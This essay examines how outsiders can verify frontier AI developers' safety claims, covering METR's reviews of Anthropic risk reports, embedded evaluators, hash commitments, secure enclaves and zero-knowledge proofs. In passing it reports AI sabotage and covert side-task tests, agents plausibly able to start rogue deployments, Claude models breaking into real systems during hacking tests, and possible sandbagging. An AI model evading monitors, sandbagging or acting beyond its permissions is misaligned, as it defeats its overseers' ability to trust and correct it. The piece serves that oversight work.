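Outsiders who test a commercial model for dangerous capabilities may break the developer's terms of use. A researcher who asks a model to carry out 200 hacking tasks looks much like a criminal, and the developer may close the account before the test ends. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit, particularly if the test involves getting around safeguards.

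A safe harbour for testers could reduce both risks. The developer would promise not to sue or ban people who follow published rules, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before making it public. A promise not to sue would be of limited use if the developer could still close a tester's account. If the developer also decides which testers qualify, it could leave out its harshest critics. The promise wouldn't bind prosecutors, so full protection would need a change in the law.

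Cost is another barrier. ARC Prize's two tests of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and $19,000. A hacking test can cost more if it allows the model as many attempts and tokens as a determined attacker would. A test with 200 tasks, five attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt would use 100 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $1 per million tokens.

The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time somebody can afford to test it. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires continued access to a model after newer ones replace it. The software around the model, called a scaffold, changes too. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, avoids commercial scaffolds because nobody can reproduce a score once the company updates the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, some scaffolds also adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that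 evaluators can't see or correct.

A developer may also change a model without announcing it. An outsider can look for this by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers over time. Suppose the model gives a particular answer in 200 of 400 attempts in release week, and in 240 of 400 a month later. The rise from 50% to 60% is about 2.9 standard errors, so something has probably changed. The outsider can't tell whether the change was to the weights, the model's hidden instructions or the software that runs it. This method also can't detect a change made between the developer's own test and the release, because the outsider has no earlier answers to compare.

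Epoch AI mentions methods for detecting whether a host has compressed a model to save money, and possibly whether it has set the model up wrongly. To use them, testers need a correctly installed local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings such as the one that fixes the model's random choices. Not every host offers that control, and outsiders have no local copy of a closed model.

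### Models that stay fixed

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't alter or withdraw their copies, and they don't need an account that someone could close. They also have white-box access, so they can train the model further to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do. Researchers could repeat Dan and colleagues' runs of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling years from now with the same weights, but could repeat the Claude and GPT runs only while Anthropic and OpenAI keep those versions available.

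Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, however. People who can't afford it have to use a hosting company, which exposes them to the errors that Epoch AI found. Outsiders also can't be sure that the weights they download are the ones the developer tested. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show that two people have the same file, but not which file the developer used in its test.

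### An accurate rerun of a bad test

Even if the outsider had matched every detail and got exactly 60%, the test itself could still be faulty. In June 2026, more than a year after testing o3, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, though many of the repairs were small. In one task, the grader required a program to report an app's name as "Sample", but the instructions didn't tell agents to drop the ending from "Sample.app". No agent they tested had solved the task, and any number of reruns could have confirmed that failure. After they added the missing instruction, all five systems they ran on it succeeded.

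Such faults may have little effect on a ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' order. A danger test compares a score with a threshold, so the size of the score matters more than the order. A 12-point increase would take the hacking model from 60% to 72%.

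A test with no faulty tasks may still measure the wrong thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests meant to measure the same trait ranked the models similarly. The ranking by accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The 200 hacking tasks might likewise mainly measure general programming skill.

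## Can a reviewer with private access check on the public's behalf?

Running a model can't settle every claim about it. Suppose a developer says that it never trained its model to do badly on hacking tests. An outsider could rerun all 200 tasks without a mistake and still not know whether the claim is true, because the evidence is in the developer's training records.

A developer can let a third party read the records it withholds from the public and publish a judgement. The judgement is an attestation if the reviewer states that it has seen the withheld records and that the public account matches them. Readers who accept an attestation still haven't seen the records, so they have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer.

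Whether this helps depends on how many problems the reviewer catches and makes public. In one version of the earlier example, 120 of 920 reassuring reports (13%) were wrong, 80 because developers lied and 40 because their tests missed the danger. If a reviewer reads the private evidence behind every reassuring report and refuses to endorse three-quarters of the lies and a quarter of the missed dangers, 850 endorsed reports remain, of which 50 (5.9%) are wrong. If the reviewer endorses everything, the figure stays at 13%.

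A reviewer should find it easier to catch lies than weak tests. If a developer reports 60% when its logs show 70%, the reviewer can find the discrepancy. But if the model scored only 60% because the developer gave it poor tools, the logs will match the report. The reviewer then has to realise that a better test would have produced a higher score, and may have to run one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, accordingly distinguishes between reviews that confirm a developer's work and reviews that involve new tests of the model.

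### What readers need to know about a review

To judge how much a review is worth, readers need to know at least:

- what the reviewer could see, and whether it could run the model
- how much time it had
- who chose the reviewer and who paid
- whether the developer could edit the review or stop its publication
- what the developer removed, and whether that mattered to the conclusion.

If developers can block publication, readers can be misled even when every published review is honest. Suppose ten developers invite reviewers in, and three block publication after seeing damning drafts. The public sees seven favourable reviews and may think the whole industry is doing well. If all ten developers had announced their reviews at the start, people would notice that three were missing.

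METR has answered many of these questions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### October 2025: an answer that changed

The series begins with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR worked on the review for about ten weeks. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy.

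METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

One of those answers changed because METR asked about it. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training puts pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, the reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have discovered this by questioning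 the released model.

METR had less success in checking the other answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account didn't substantially conflict with the checklist. If one employee in ten knew of a problem, one random interview would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have a 65% chance. But people who answer their employer's call for volunteers aren't a random sample. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

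METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered concerned the estimates of computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be more confident that nothing was missing elsewhere.

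METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been overconfident about how much the model's written reasoning would reveal. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement and made no changes.

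### March 2026: objections settled in private

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, had a much shorter timetable. METR received the report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later and submitted the final text for the company's approval on 4 March. METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

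Some of the answers led METR to drop its objections. For example, Anthropic had written that it had no confidence in one test result because it hadn't elicited the model's best performance. It didn't give the score, so readers couldn't tell whether it was low or alarming. Anthropic confirmed privately that the score was low, and METR withdrew the objection. Anthropic then added information on this point to a revised report.

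Another answer concerned Opus 4.6's published result on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. Without the review, readers would have had no reason to draw either conclusion.

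Some problems could be found without private access. To show the limits of the model's abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But its system card disclosed that three had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

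Any outsider who compared the two documents could have noticed this. The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no from the start, as many as 17% of all employees might still have said yes.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to everyone, and the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

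Anthropic had the right to veto this review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic's publication check led to one change: METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. METR published one version of the review for the original report and another for Anthropic's revision, and recommends the first. Readers can therefore see how METR assessed the original report, although that assessment already takes Anthropic's private answers into account.

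### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case. The company had argued that Opus 4.6, and any weaker model it had made, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

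Anthropic had again relied on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a possible danger, since AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, much as some graders record skipped tasks as failures. Readers could not have found this mistake from the company's summary alone, but a table of anonymous answers would have been enough.

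METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned how weak the company's argument was.

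The verdict also had a limited scope. By May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### October and November 2026: evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

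Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, private answers had mostly eased METR's concerns. Readers therefore can't assume that withheld evidence would reassure them, or that a developer withholds it only because it is damaging. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review too, but it did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's check.

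By then METR was already working with much better access on a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic provided between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, along with internal measurements from training, and could ask Anthropic's researchers what the figures meant. It did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

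Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

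Brinsa gives an example of how much wording can matter. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate, which appeared only in the private version, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but would also have fit a figure of 1.5.

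METR's companion review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider could have suspected this, but with far less evidence.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. If so, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But readers can't judge whether this is true of any particular redaction, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

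### A report on four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The companies decided which private information METR could disclose.

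METR looked for evidence that agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning they would run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. METR ran its own tests as well as reading the companies' accounts, so its review did more than confirm someone else's work.

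The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that no company had removed information important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR decided what counted as important and says this judgment was subjective. Companies had also removed a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims, which METR did not mention individually. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that it would have reached the same conclusions without the removed material, but they can't tell from the statement how strong the remaining evidence is.

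The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered a real improvement on some earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company had approved private information for the report, it could withdraw without an announcement. A company with an alarming private report could therefore have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part.

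METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims that are hard to defend is normal caution, but if a reviewer applies that caution mainly to unflattering claims, its reports will tend to make the companies look better than the evidence does.

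A customer or an official choosing between developers would want the comparisons that METR avoided. A report on four companies could have included them, but the companies might then have refused to take part.

### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would work inside the company, check whether it followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the team to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee.

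Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR such access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's six-person team received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

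Embedded reviewers can follow up a surprising answer the same day and look at records that nobody thought to send them. They may also be able to start before the company has written its report. If the company does not select every document they see, it has fewer chances to leave out a damaging one. But the public benefits only from what the reviewers can publish, and the arrangements at OpenAI show how much that can vary.

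OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside the company for four months. It will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

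Apollo faces a tighter restriction on what employees tell it, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects employees and guards against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI control over whether Apollo can publish employee accounts that might contradict the company's documents, unless Apollo can find the same information in the records.

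Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. This arrangement may make models safer, but it gives outsiders much less information than Apollo's reports should. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a research organisation.

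Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources needed for a particular assessment. An employee can usually look around more freely and might come across a problem outside the agreed topic.

In their January 2026 work on auditing, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such arrangements. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, and level 4 is continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Readers could use a review's level to judge how much it can rule out, without studying its contract. METR's early reviews would probably rank low on this scale. A developer determined to deceive METR in 2025 could have given false answers to the checklist,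 and one interview would have been unlikely to expose them.

### The case for private access, and for publishing more

Defenders of private review argue that some claims can't be checked any other way. For instance, training records can show whether a developer put pressure on a model's reasoning, but conversations with the released model can't reliably show this. Publishing some evidence would also help attackers or competitors. Anthropic gives these reasons for letting evaluators see information that it won't publish.

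Preparing for a review can also help a developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

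While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that an earlier search had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The same episode shows a limit of private access. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 in February and March, after the incident but months before Anthropic found it, so Anthropic can't have told METR about it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had failed to notice that gap earlier too. A reviewer who reads only what the company has already found will miss whatever the company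 missed, so the reviewer needs to search the raw records itself.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside investigations are valuable but wants them to produce public evidence. She worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI company. She thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that investigators should therefore work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing the data that bear on them.

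Under her proposal, readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement. Seeing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a careful reviewer from an overly friendly one, which readers can't do when both publish only the words "low risk".

Cotra acknowledges that complete openness isn't possible. For example, METR published a methodology for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code. Her standard is also hard to reconcile with the November assessment, where METR had some of its best access yet but could publish only a minority of its most informative evidence. METR might have been allowed to publish more if it had asked for less sensitive material, but it would then have known less about Anthropic's research.

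### Independence

Developers usually choose their reviewers. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a non-profit that takes donations, but it can't do these reviews unless companies give it access. Its own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that its need for access affects its decisions. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

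Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties.

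The comparison with banks supports Gyges on authority. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing a critical report, whereas Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary. But METR has published criticism that a captive reviewer would probably have left out. It wrote that one report didn't support its own conclusion and that another was far from adequate, and it disclosed its own social ties. This is evidence of independence, but it can't show how many criticisms METR softened or dropped.

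Developers also have few organisations to choose from. METR took part in the four-company pilot and now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can recognise a weak safeguard at one company because it has seen a better one elsewhere. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it could miss it in reviews of several leading developers at once. More reviewers would reduce that risk, but would also let a developer shop around for a lenient one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

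### Do the findings change decisions?

Private review has so far had its clearest effect on what developers write. After METR's questions in 2025, Anthropic corrected its account of the pressure on its models' reasoning. In 2026, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones because Anthropic had revised the Opus 4.6 report. These changes gave readers more accurate reports.

There are also some signs that private review affects practice. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning of future models, and Anthropic then suggested steps that METR described as promising. Suggested steps are weaker evidence than completed ones, and Anthropic might have acted without METR's advice.

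Evidence that outside reviews affect release decisions is much harder to find. The reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 appeared after the public had those models, so they couldn't have delayed either release. METR used the weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe. That was reasonable for judging the model in March, but this evidence didn't exist when the developer decided to release it. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise found little proof that outside evaluations change developers' decisions.

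Private review may change what developers do, even though there is no proof that it does. A developer that expects a reviewer to read its records may run better tests or delay a risky model before the review begins, and outsiders would rarely hear about it. Developers could make the effect visible by publishing in advance which findings would delay a release and giving the reviewer enough time to report before the release date.

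## What can a developer still prove when the evidence must stay secret?

Some of developers' reasons for keeping evidence secret are good, but each covers only part of the evidence. Even for that part, a developer can offer more than its own word or that of a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement. It can make any later change to the hidden files detectable, run the test on a computer that neither it nor the outside checker can look inside, or publish a mathematical proof of the score.

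### What each reason for secrecy blocks

A developer has reason to withhold dangerous tasks, the transcripts that solve them, and the version of the model without safeguards, because they could teach somebody to attack a network or grow a virus. That risk doesn't justify withholding the threshold, the number of attempts or the list of tasks the model solved. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, but a cybersecurity transcript tends to become less dangerous once people have repaired the flaw it exploits, so a developer could publish many of those transcripts after a year or two.

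Test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. On a test of dangerous capabilities, such a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least an error on the safe side. It would be worse if a developer that knew an outside tester's questions trained its model to fail those specific questions.

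Trade secrets are valuable too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars and cite an estimate that better designs halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to hand over weights or describe its training in full. It can still say which checkpoint it tested, because an arbitrary code can identify a version without describing it. Bucknall and colleagues also mention less respectable motives for secrecy. Keeping training data secret can protect a company from copyright claims, and being vague about versions would let it test one model and sell another.

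Another risk is that hostile states and others could steal a model or tamper with it while outsiders test it remotely, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They preferred tests on the developer's premises but thought these were not feasible in early 2025. By October 2026, however, METR had staff working inside Anthropic.

Outside testers also have secrets to keep, such as the details of their test procedures. Bucknall and colleagues compare their position with that of the regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and weakened the emissions controls at all other times. Volkswagen might not have been able to do this without knowing the procedure in such detail. An AI developer usually knows when somebody is testing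 its model and controls the machines that run it, so it wouldn't need to detect the test.

Testers normally reach a closed model through the developer's own servers, which receive every question in plain text. The developer can promise to keep no record, but the testers can't verify that. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide. Hiding a test from the developer can also make it less effective. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods.

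None of these reasons justifies withholding the conclusion. The table shows what each might justify withholding from the other three kinds of disclosure.

| Reason | Method | Raw results | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Details of dangerous tasks | Transcripts of dangerous successes | The version without safeguards |
| Leaks into training data | Questions and answers | Transcripts, which contain the questions | Nothing |
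| Trade secrets | Some details of training and scaffold | Perhaps the model's written reasoning, which rivals could learn from | Weights and internals |
| Security | Details of safeguards | Little or nothing | Weights and internals |
| Testers' own secrecy | Questions and scoring rules, while the test is in use | Transcripts | Nothing, but testers need access that the developer can't watch |

A list of 200 scores without the questions survives every row.

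### Publishing part of the test

Reed and colleagues suggested publishing a redacted sample question, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the other tasks are similar, and a developer that chooses its own sample will probably choose a good one.

A developer can also publish most of its tasks and keep a random selection in reserve. Suppose it publishes 150 of the 200 hacking tasks, and its next model solves 80% of those but only 60% of the 50 reserved ones. That 20-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error of 7.7 points, so the model has probably seen the published tasks. The reserved score is more trustworthy, but with only 50 tasks it has a margin of error of about 14 points. NIST's voluntary *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme tests models only on data that their developers haven't seen.

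A harmless substitute is a task that needs the same skills as the real test but has a safe target, such as a software flaw that everyone has already repaired or a harmless bacterium in place of a dangerous one. Outsiders can run it themselves and read every transcript, but they also need evidence that scores on the substitute track scores on the real test. The developer could supply some by running several of its models on both and publishing both scores for each, though readers would have to take the real test scores on trust.

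### Committing to a file

A cryptographic hash is a strong kind of checksum, a code that anyone can compute from a file with a public formula. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to recover the file from its code. A developer can therefore commit itself to a file without revealing it by publishing the file's hash. For the 200-task test, it could do this in three steps.

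1. Before the test, the developer writes down the tasks, the checkpoint, the number of attempts, the grader and the 65% threshold. It adds a long random number to the file and publishes the file's hash.
2. After the test, it saves the score and transcript for each task in a separate file, adds a new random number to each, and publishes the 200 hashes.
3. Later, it reveals some or all of the files, including the random numbers. Anyone can compute the hashes again and compare.

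The random numbers stop readers from guessing a file's contents. If a file contained only the words "task 17: failed", a reader could hash that phrase and "task 17: solved" and see which result matched the published hash.

The first hash prevents the developer from raising the threshold after seeing a score of 66% and pretending that it was always higher. The second set of hashes makes spot checks possible. Suppose the model solved 140 tasks, but the developer recorded 20 of them as failures to bring the total down to 120. After the developer publishes the hashes, a public lottery picks ten of the 80 reported failures, and the developer has to show those files to a reviewer. The chance that the ten include at least one of the falsified results is 95%. If the lottery drew from all 200 tasks, the chance would be only 66%. The developer can't change a file after the draw, because its hash would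 no longer match.

But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed. If the developer forged the transcripts before publishing the hashes, the forged transcripts will still match. The developer could also run the test five times in private and publish the hash of only the lowest result. To prevent that, the lottery could supply the starting number for the model's random choices, so that only one run would count. This works only if the developer's software can reproduce a run exactly.

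Anthropic already publishes hashes of findings that it can't yet disclose. Claude models have found thousands of security flaws in open-source software, and describing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 hashes as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). At first, each entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, marked, so readers can count the withdrawals.

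The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the page from that day. A hash also doesn't show that a finding is correct, since a false alarm can be hashed in the same way as a real flaw. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidate flaws they reviewed, and Anthropic reported others to maintainers without that check.

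These entries are software flaws, not test results, but the same method would work for a table of scores and would cost almost nothing.

### Running the test where nobody can look

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't see into while it runs. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an outside tester can use one.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that chip's signature.
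2. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a new key. It also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The chip signs the list of hashes. The developer and the tester each compare the list with the software they agreed to use. If that software is open source, they can build it themselves to find out what the hashes should be.
4. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases only the result they agreed on.
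5. The enclave shuts down and the key disappears.

When the code itself is secret, the owner can hide parts of it. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

The signature shows that specific software produced a specific result from the hidden inputs, provided that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire and nobody has broken the chip's protection. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves. It cites several known kinds of attack on them, including side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect clues such as timing.

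In the first trial for AI testing, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. Nothing in that trial was secret. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had run a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, taken from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. The trial kept the prompts hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the testers.

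Trask and colleagues reported that encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort than the computing. Their paper describes the set-up without giving the model's scores, so it shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

They acknowledge the gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Nobody outside Google could rebuild one layer of the software exactly, because that requires Google's private keys. A Google service also signed and verified the final report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. AVERI had better protection than a promise not to keep records, but it still had to trust Google in several places.

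The trial protected an outside tester's questions from the developer. To support a developer's own danger test, an enclave would have to sign a different statement, that the model identified by one hash solved 120 of the 200 tasks identified by other hashes. Neither trial did this. The largest models are also far too big for one chip. Trask and colleagues name clusters of encrypted machines as their next step, so enclave tests of a leading model were still only planned in November 2026.

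### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that a hidden model gave a certain answer to a certain question. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If two tables, A and B, each have 4,096 rows and columns, computing their product by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claim that the product is C, a reader can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use related methods to check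 every step of a model's computation, and can apply them to numbers that the reader never sees.

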